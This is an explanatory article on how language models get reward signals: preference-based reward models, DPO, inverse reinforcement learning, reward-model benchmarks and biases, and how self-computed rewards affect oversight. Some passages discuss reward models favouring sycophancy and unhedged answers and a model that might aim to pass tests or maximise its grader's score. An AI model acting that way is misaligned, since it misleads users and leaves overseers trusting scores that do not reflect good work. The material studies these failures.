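# Learned reward functions for language models: how a model might acquire its own reward signal, and what that changes about oversight

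## What a reward function does in training, and who supplies it

A reward function is a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that change a system to increase that number. Board games come with a reward function that gives one for a win and zero for a loss. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly do work that has no such rule. For example, nobody can write a program that recognises a tactful letter or a clear explanation. Developers therefore use machine learning to infer the reward from data, most often from people's choices between two answers to the same question. Some developers now let the model being trained compute part of the reward itself.

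A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, and rewards come in only later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this later training into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. Only the last two need a reward. Lambert illustrates the combined effect of all three with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, before any of these stages, gives the right name and then drifts into executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through all of them, gives a two-sentence answer.

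### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a request to multiply 17 by 24. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The policy writes several responses, which differ because it draws each word at random according to its probabilities. A grader then scores each response. The grader may be a short program that looks for 408, a separate neural network, a person, or the policy itself given a different prompt. The training software then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

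How much more likely depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice, compares each response with the others in its group. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, give the formula for this comparison, the "advantage" of response i:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the response's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one of four responses reaches 408 and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one has about −0.58. For each response, the software computes the weight change that would make it more probable and multiplies that change by the advantage. It then adds up the results, with a cap on how far one step may move the policy.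 If all four responses had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the grader's scores would not change the policy.

Training uses the score only as a multiplier on the weight update. It doesn't use the grader's reasons, so a 1 from a careful mathematician has the same effect as a 1 from a faulty script.

### A decision process with the reward missing

The standard formalism for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that determines which state follows an action, and a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation in these terms. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition rule appends that token to the text. In their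 example, the initial state is "The color of the sky". The policy picks "is", so the state becomes "The color of the sky is". The policy then picks "blue", and the episode ends.

In text generation, the next state after each action is known in advance, whereas a robot has to learn by trial how its arm responds to a motor command. Only the reward is missing, so Sun and van der Schaar write the problem as MDP\R, a decision process without its reward function. They argue that developers must generate the reward from data, for example by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. They extend the argument to mathematics, where they say no oracle is available to check whether a solution is correct. That seems a little strong for arithmetic like 17 × 24, where a program can calculate the answer, but someone did have to supply the answers for most problem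 sets.

The model usually receives a reward only once, at the end of its response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the reward in this case as zero for every token before the last and R(x, y) for the last, where x is the prompt and y is the complete response. Training then applies a single number to hundreds or thousands of choices. If a solution reaches the correct answer, 408, through two mistakes that cancel out, the update makes those mistakes more likely along with the correct steps.

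Pan and colleagues also count the states. A vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of H allow V^H different texts, which comes to 10^500 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens. No dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of these texts. A reward model, a neural network that developers train to serve as the reward function, therefore has to extrapolate, and it has to extrapolate further as training moves the policy towards texts unlike those in the dataset.

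Lambert points out another way that training language models differs from textbook reinforcement learning, which treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. With language models, whoever controls the training run can replace the reward like any other component.

### The penalised objective and its solution

A reward that rests on limited data will be wrong somewhere, and optimisation favours whatever the errors overrate. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the reference model, normally a copy of the policy from the start of training. Lambert gives the objective, which in terms of prompt x and response y reads:

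maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the average reward of responses from the policy π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same responses. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy more strongly favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets how much the divergence counts against the reward.

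This problem has an exact solution. Writing both terms as averages over the policy's responses and collecting them under one logarithm turns the objective into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π⋆(·|x) )

with

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The term with Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments coincide, so the best possible policy is π⋆. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales.

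Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and there are only two possible responses. The reference model gives the flattering one with probability 0.8 and the candid one with probability 0.2. The grader scores flattery 0 and candour 1, and β is 0.5. The flattering response keeps its weight of 0.8, since exp(0) = 1. The candid response gets 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.28 gives probabilities of 35% for flattery and 65% for candour.

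This mixture has an average reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, which leaves 0.41. A policy that was always candid would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, which leaves only 0.20, no more than the unchanged reference model gets. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, from 1 to 0.1 raises the optimal share of candid answers from 40% to 99.98%.

Only differences between scores matter here, since adding five points to both responses doesn't change the result. If the grader wrongly gives a bad response one extra point, its odds against any other response rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, accordingly recommends the penalty as a stabiliser when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. Solving the formula for r gives an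 implicit reward, which anybody can calculate from the probabilities of a trained model and its reference without a separate reward model.

Training only approximates π⋆, and developers vary the method. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's social chatbots, uses a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints as the reference, so the reference changes during training. Some teams drop the penalty altogether; *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. As β falls to zero, π⋆ puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and nothing offsets the grader's mistakes.

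### Who can change the reward

The derivation holds for any fixed r, whatever its origin. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts rewards by source: people, predefined rules, tools such as compilers, knowledge bases, trained models, and the policy's critique of its own output. For oversight, it is more useful to sort them by who can change the reward once training has started, which gives five arrangements.

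The most rigid reward function is a check that designers write. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with rules that scored the accuracy and format of its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on a later model series, still describes rule-based verifiers and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify.

Where no such check exists, developers can train a reward model on human comparisons and then freeze it. Skywork-Reward, which Wu cites, is one such model, trained on several sets of human-labelled preferences. If developers train a policy against it without gathering new labels, the policy's target stays fixed.

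At Meta, Nie and colleagues instead train new reward models in each development cycle. They deploy a chat model, collect annotators' rankings and signals from real users, train the reward models on this data, and train the next chat model against them. They went through 15 versions this way. The annotators' preferences provide the main reward. The user signals, such as whether somebody continues the conversation, proved too noisy for more than a supporting role.

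DeepSeek reduces human involvement further. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself judges responses against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). This replaces a separate reward model that outputs only a score. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging and answering together. According to DeepSeek's report, a small and diverse set of human annotations is enough. Because the judge and writer share weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge, although nobody decided to change it.

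In the last arrangement, the policy also helps write the criteria. Guan and colleagues, at Alibaba, have one model write eight responses to a query, examine them, and propose four sets of new criteria. Criteria that pass a validity check count towards the reward. This is still unusual. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), in most training with rubrics the criteria come from outside the policy's training and stay fixed.

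| Origin of the reward | Who can change it during training | Example | What the policy's updates leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check written by designers | Designers only | Verifiers and test cases in *DeepSeek-V4* | The whole check |
| Learned from human data, then frozen | Nobody, unless developers replace it | Skywork-Reward, as Wu describes it | The whole reward model |
| Learned, then refreshed with new human data | Developers, annotators and users | Meta's chatbots (Nie and colleagues) | The reward model within a cycle; the annotators' judgement |
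| Computed by the policy | The policy, through its own updates | The policy as judge in *DeepSeek-V4* | The human annotations |
| Criteria written or revised by the policy | The policy, through what it writes | *EvoRubric* (Guan and colleagues) | Base rubrics, validity checker and grader, all frozen |

The rows are not ranked by quality. Fresh labels can correct a reward model's mistakes, whereas a frozen model keeps them for the whole run. A policy that writes criteria does not necessarily control its score. In *EvoRubric*, a separate frozen model applies the criteria, and in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the policy earns credit for a criterion only if meeting it goes together with a correct final answer. Much depends on such outside checks, because *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of feedback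 loops and drifting criteria when rubrics and policy evolve together.

### Three meanings of "its own reward"

The phrase "a model with its own reward" can describe different situations. It may mean only that the reward is learned rather than written by a programmer, as with Skywork-Reward, where the reward comes from a separate network. It may mean that the policy itself computes the reward, as in DeepSeek's method for hard tasks. Or it may mean that the trained model has a goal, meaning that something in its weights steers its behaviour towards some outcome across many situations, including those with no grader.

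Training on a learned or self-computed reward does not imply that a model has a goal in this last sense. The reward is a number that the training software uses to scale weight updates, and the policy need not receive it as an input. An update strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring text, and different dispositions can produce the same text. For example, a model trained to write code against a set of tests might end up aiming at correct code, aiming to pass whatever tests are present, or having many programming habits and no real aim. If all three produce the same programs on the training prompts, they get the same reward, so the reward does not favor any of them.

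A policy that grades its own outputs can be skilled at scoring an essay against a rubric without being disposed to maximise that score when it writes. DeepSeek's procedure separates the reward from the final model still further, because only specialist models go through reinforcement learning. The final model then learns to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists, in a stage that uses no reward.

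The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model could acquire a goal from a check that its designers wrote by hand. That goal could be the reward itself. If a model learned what its grader rewards and aimed for that, it would score well, and training would reinforce the behavior. On the training prompts, its scores could be indistinguishable from those of a model whose goal is working code.

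## Learning a reward from human comparisons

When no program can check an answer, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to write to a professor about a late assignment. One response drafts an apology and proposes a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. An annotator picks the apology, and the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, with no score or reason for the choice.

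Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard statistical model for comparison data in 1952. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents by reinforcement learning. Their annotators compared trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in its environment (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*). Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to instruction-following language models in 2022. In this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then use it to train the policy.

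### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a score r, which the annotator perceives with some random error, and that the annotator picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

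Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The logarithm of the odds converts choices back into a gap in scores. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the gap is log(73/27), or about 1, and if 88 do, it is log(88/12), or about 2. The scale therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over another, so a gap of 2 does not mean that A is twice as good.

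The scores also have to be consistent across pairs. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model scores A two points above C and predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs one number instead of word probabilities. They then look for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. For each comparison, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, training lowers the loss

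−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred response is a point ahead, and 1.31 if it is a point behind. Each comparison shifts the scores in favor of the response the annotator chose, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other response. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose A. When A is a point ahead, the model gives it a probability of 0.73, so each of the 73 choices for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and each of the 27 choices for B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. The two totals are equal, so the fit settles at a gap of one point.

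Most datasets hold only one verdict per pair, and the loss on that verdict keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards widens. Comparisons of similar responses limit the gap, and so does stopping training early. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adds label smoothing, which treats every label as if it had a 10% chance of being wrong. This adds a penalty of 0.1 times the gap, so the loss for a single verdict is lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2.

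Giving each response a single score assumes that annotators want roughly the same thing. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) cite an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on a widely used Anthropic dataset, where chance would give 50%. If annotators split evenly between two responses, the responses get equal scores, whether everyone is indifferent or two camps hold firm and opposite views. The paper also cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when annotators differ in ways the data do not record, Bradley–Terry fitting amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win. If 60% of people slightly prefer a short answer and 40% badly need the long one, the short answer gets the higher score. The paper's alternative samples many scores for each response, and these form more distinct clusters as human disagreement grows.

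### Reward models and their tests in 2025 and 2026

Bradley–Terry scoring is still one of two dominant designs for reward models, according to Wang, He and colleagues. In the other, a language model writes its verdict as text. *GRAM* trained both kinds on the same data and found the scoring model more accurate on test items from the same source as that data, and the text-based model more accurate on items from elsewhere.

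Developers test a reward model on responses whose relative quality they already know, and count how often it gives the best one the highest score. RewardBench, the most widely used test, no longer separates strong models well. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) says results on it are close to saturation and that it favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences. Some RewardBench prompts also got into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward removed 4,957 pairs from their dataset that overlapped with these prompts.

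*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Models that led on the old test score 20 or more points lower on this one. The best model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1%. It scores 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on maths and only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a judge, has a lower average of 79.5% but a higher maths score of 89.8%.

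RM-Bench tests whether presentation can outweigh content in a reward model's scores. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results for a range of models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gets 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. With less than a third as many parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gets 86.5% of the hard pairs right, and another version gets 93.5%. Reward models have improved a great deal on this weakness.

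A reward model's high benchmark score still doesn't guarantee that it will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark closely tracked performance when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished responses. In reinforcement learning, performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even when the reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark.

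### Biases that remain

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for systematic errors in five reward models, including the Skywork model that was still leading RewardBench 2. To test for length bias, they generated three answers to each of a set of school maths questions: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a correct one padded to about 480. An older model, based on DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct from wrong answers of similar length, but often scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes made the opposite error and scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

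All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models usually gave the higher score to the one without the hedge. Training a policy on such scores creates an incentive to drop caveats whether or not its answers are right, although Fein and colleagues did not test how much policies learn to do this.

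The sycophancy test used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the benchmark leader did so in 31%. Each model had ranked the same answers correctly without the suggestion, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the change.

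Some of these faults have a simple remedy. For hedging, for example, Fein and colleagues averaged the network's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as a direction, and removed that direction from every activation before the network computed its score. The method reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer position, and removing all three directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

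The biases come from the data. Annotators choose longer responses more often, so a reward model can lower its loss by using length to predict their preferences. Confidence and agreement with the user are similar cues. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that if developers correct for length alone, optimisation may shift to these other cues.

Reward models that learn from labels of correct and incorrect solutions, rather than from human comparisons, can also learn shortcuts. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied such models for maths in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They had a language model write 16 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they deleted the question from the reward model's input, accuracy was still 66.1%. This is less alarming than it sounds, since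 a worked solution often repeats the numbers in the problem. But it does suggest that these models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, so a coherent solution to the wrong problem might receive a high reward.

### Why the comparisons go stale

A reward model learns from responses that earlier policies wrote, and training then moves the policy away from those responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the fitted model is, at best, the closest approximation to human judgement on the old policy's text, and that a different model would generally be closest on the new policy's text. Even unlimited comparisons of old responses would not remove this error. The argument assumes that the network cannot represent human judgement exactly, so it must make errors somewhere, and fitting puts them where data are scarce.

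Suppose readers like explanations better as they grow to 300 words and worse beyond that, but every response in the dataset has between 100 and 300 words. A reward model that gives longer responses higher scores fits these comparisons well. The policy learns to write 300 words, then 600, and its reward keeps rising even though readers like the longer explanations less. A few comparisons of 300-word and 600-word responses would expose the mistake, but the dataset has none because the old policy never wrote 600 words.

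Developers therefore sample responses from the current policy, ask people to compare them, and fit the reward model again. Nie and colleagues do this at Meta in each development cycle. New comparisons probably also help because crude mistakes become rare as the policy improves, so people have to judge finer differences between responses than earlier annotators usually did.

There are cheaper substitutes for collecting new human comparisons. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the policy and reward models together, and statisticians have long corrected for such shifts by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. Neither approach by itself adds human judgments of the new kind of text. In the example, reweighting the answers under 300 words would not show that readers dislike 600-word answers.

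### The reward inside the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy π⋆ under the KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

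r(x, y) = β · log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. When Zeng and colleagues subtract one from the other, Z cancels. Replacing π⋆ with the policy π that is in training then gives the DPO loss:

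−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the earlier reward-model loss, with the implicit reward β · log(π/π_ref) replacing the output of a separate network. Minimizing this loss fits a reward function to the comparisons and trains the policy at the same time.

In the business-plan example, where β was 0.5 and the probability of candour rose from 0.2 to 0.65, the implicit reward is 0.5 · log(0.65/0.2), or 0.59, for candour and 0.5 · log(0.35/0.8), or −0.41, for flattery. These rewards differ by 1, as the original scores did, and adding β · log Z (0.41) to each recovers those scores, 1 and 0. If 73% of annotators prefer the candid answer, DPO moves the policy towards giving it 65% of the time.

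DPO is simpler and takes less compute because it needs no separate reward model and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. In its basic form, it learns only from a fixed set of pairs, which become less representative of the policy's outputs as the policy changes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* describes iterative versions that update the reference model or generate new pairs from the current policy.

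The main difference for oversight is that developers can't freeze, inspect or replace the reward separately from the policy, because every update changes both. But the model doesn't control the human labels, and as long as they supply the training signal, it is not learning from its own judgement.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

Developers can also use an implicit reward to score new responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such rewards with explicit reward models trained from the same language models with the same data and loss. The explicit models compute their score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that encodes much of its meaning.

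Razin and colleagues found evidence against a popular explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, that the network has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, because these are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the same network wrote no valid routes. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has risen relative to the reference model. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion gives a high reward to an answer that the model will practically never produce.

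Razin and colleagues attribute this to wording. Suppose training favours "Yes" over "No" as a reply to some statement. In an explicit model, the score of "Absolutely" tends to rise too, because its hidden representation is closer to that of "Yes". An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, and "Absolutely" is a likely alternative to "Yes" in the same position, so making "Yes" more probable can make "Absolutely" less probable. For a simplified case with one-word responses and fixed hidden representations, they prove that the implicit reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy on words outside the training data.

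In a controlled experiment, they trained both kinds of model to favour agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four phrasings of each. Both ranked those phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones fell to about 2% accuracy, ranking disagreement above agreement almost every time.

They then ran larger tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

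| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

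The explicit models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. The implicit models did ten points better when both kinds had trained on chat and then had to score maths and code, which Razin and colleagues leave for future work to explain. All the models are small by current standards, and the figures measure how well each reward ranks responses, not how well a DPO-trained policy writes. The implicit models' weakness with changed wording matters most when developers use a policy's implicit reward to label new text, because a good answer in unfamiliar words may then score below a bad one in familiar words.

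## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration is a single good response that isn't paired with a worse one, such as a tactful apology to a professor for a late assignment. Developers usually train a model to reproduce such responses. With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they instead infer a reward function that would make the demonstrations likely, then train the model on that reward. They can also use the reward to score new text or choose among several responses. Some researchers apply IRL to models that are already trained, to estimate what their training rewarded.

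### From optimal behaviour to probable behaviour

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the standard statement of the problem, which is to find a reward function for which an expert's behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that assigns zero to everything, since every behaviour is then optimal.

The condition also fits poorly with people whose behaviour varies. Suppose a customer-service agent apologises in 80% of replies to complaints. If replies with and without an apology are both optimal, they must have equal rewards, so the inferred reward doesn't reflect the agent's clear tendency to apologise.

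Brian Ziebart and colleagues dropped the assumption of perfect behaviour in 2008. In their maximum-entropy version, a response is exponentially more likely the more reward it earns:

P(y|x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

As before, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A response with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. If an apology has reward w and a reply without one has reward 0, the agent apologises with probability exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1). This probability is 0.8 when w is log 4, or about 1.39, so w measures how strongly the agent leans towards apologising.

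Developers fit the reward by finding the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. The name "maximum entropy" comes from another way to derive the same reward, which the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* by Zeng and colleagues explains. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as whether a reply contains an apology. Many policies would match the demonstrations' average on each feature. The fitted reward corresponds to the most random of these policies, which adds no pattern beyond those averages.

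Ziebart's formula also gives the best policy π⋆ under the KL penalty when β is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. Methods for language models replace this uniform model with a real reference model, so the reward has to account only for the difference between the demonstrations and what the reference model would have written.

### Copying tokens and matching whole responses

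The ordinary way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives to each token the expert wrote, given the text before it. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. The model trains only on continuing the expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own, so one odd token can lead to text unlike any demonstration.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes how such errors compound. As a rough illustration, suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each token, and everything after an error is bad. A response of 100 tokens then has half a bad token on average, and one of 1,000 tokens has about 48. The average number of bad tokens grows roughly with the square of the length, which is the main theoretical argument for going beyond copying.

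That argument is open to dispute. In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues cite a recent analysis, backed by experiments, in which the guarantees for copying do not get worse with length, provided training finds the exact minimum of the copying loss. Training a neural network does not reach an exact minimum, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much the remaining error matters.

Copying also penalises some errors much more than others. It minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy, which becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something an expert wrote. The divergence rises only slightly if the policy gives a little probability to responses the experts wouldn't write. If a policy reproduces the experts' distribution 90% of the time and writes nonsense the other 10%, the divergence is only 0.11 nats. A method that samples the policy's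 own responses and scores them can penalise the nonsense directly.

At Google DeepMind, Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether IRL could replace copying in fine-tuning. Their main method adapts an earlier algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, which needs only the fixed demonstrations. They rewrote its loss for each token as

−log π(a|s) + λ · ( V(s) + log π(a|s) − γ · V(s′) )²

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and s′ is the text with that token added. V, the value of a text, is the reward still to come from that point, and γ slightly discounts later reward. The first term trains the model to copy the demonstrations. The bracketed expression is the reward the policy implies for the token, up to scale, so the second term discourages extreme rewards and ties each token to the value of what follows. Setting λ to zero leaves only the first term.

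Inferring a reward from demonstrations was tested on models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters, with tasks such as summarisation and school maths. It did as well as or better than training the model to copy the demonstrations, most clearly in maths, and the outputs were more varied. An adversarial method was also tested, but it had to start from a model already trained by copying and needed extra loss terms to keep training stable. The gains were modest, but they came from the same demonstrations that copying uses.

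### Training the reward and the policy in turn

Adversarial methods descend from generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. For a language model, one round has four steps:

1. The policy writes responses to the prompts that the demonstrations answer.
2. The training software fits a reward that scores the demonstrations above the policy's responses.
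3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score higher, usually with a KL penalty.
4. The updated policy writes new responses, and the software fits the reward again.

The fourth step is necessary because this reward becomes outdated as the policy changes, just as one fitted to human comparisons does. For example, if every early response was too blunt, the reward mostly measures politeness and is little use for judging a policy that has become polite.

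Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, derive this alternation from the maximum-entropy principle. They look for the reward whose best policy, under the KL penalty, makes the demonstrations most probable. The direction in which to change the reward's parameters θ is

average of ∇r over the demonstrations − average of ∇r over the policy's responses

where ∇r is the change in θ that would raise the score of a given response fastest. In the customer-service example, ∇r is 1 for an apology and 0 otherwise. With w at zero the policy apologises half the time, so the difference is 0.8 − 0.5 and w goes up. At w = 1.39 the policy apologises in 80% of replies, the difference is zero, and the fit stops.

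In practice, the reward model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, using each demonstration as the preferred response and a sample from the policy as the rejected one. This requires no human comparisons. The drawback is that the labels indicate a response's quality only indirectly, through its source. If the policy writes a better response than the demonstration, the loss still lowers that response's score.

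In the first experiment, the demonstrations were 10,000 summaries written by a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters was first trained to imitate them, then went through rounds of fitting a reward model and reinforcement learning. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's summaries above the larger model's in 24% of cases after imitation and 33% at the end. The reward model also got better at predicting human choices that were not in its training data. However, the larger model had itself been trained on human comparisons, so its summaries reflected those preferences, which weakens the evidence that this method can do without preference data.

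A second experiment used Mistral-7B and a dataset of dialogues. Two rounds raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 5.37 to 6.60. The learned reward improved unevenly on RewardBench:

| RewardBench category | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% |
| Hard chat | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% |

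Average quality on this benchmark rose by 14 points, but the reward lost its ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, doing about as well as guessing. Perhaps the dialogues contained few refusals, so the demonstrations didn't teach the reward to value them.

The comparison method in these tests, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), uses no separate reward model. It applies the DPO loss, with demonstrations as the preferred responses and the previous policy's outputs as the rejected ones. Its MT-Bench score was 6.16 after the first round but fell to 3.29 after the second. Part of the reason may be that implicit rewards work poorly on new wording, as Razin and colleagues found, but one sequence of runs can't confirm this.

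### PARED and its readable features

A reward model with billions of weights can separate demonstrations from samples using cues that nobody has noticed. PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), restricts the cues in advance by reducing each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five automatically detected topics, and the length. A logistic classifier takes these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products (44 terms in total) and estimates the probability D that the response is a demonstration. The reward is log D, so a response with D = 0.5 gets −0.69 and one with D = 0.9 gets −0.11.

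Developers can read the weights on these terms and see what the reward favours, but the reward doesn't measure anything outside them. Wiliński and colleagues show that the classifier can do no better than chance once the 44 terms have the same averages in the demonstrations and the policy's outputs. A policy could reach that point and still make factual errors that the helpfulness score misses. Developers can read the weight on that score, but the score itself comes from an opaque grader, the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3.

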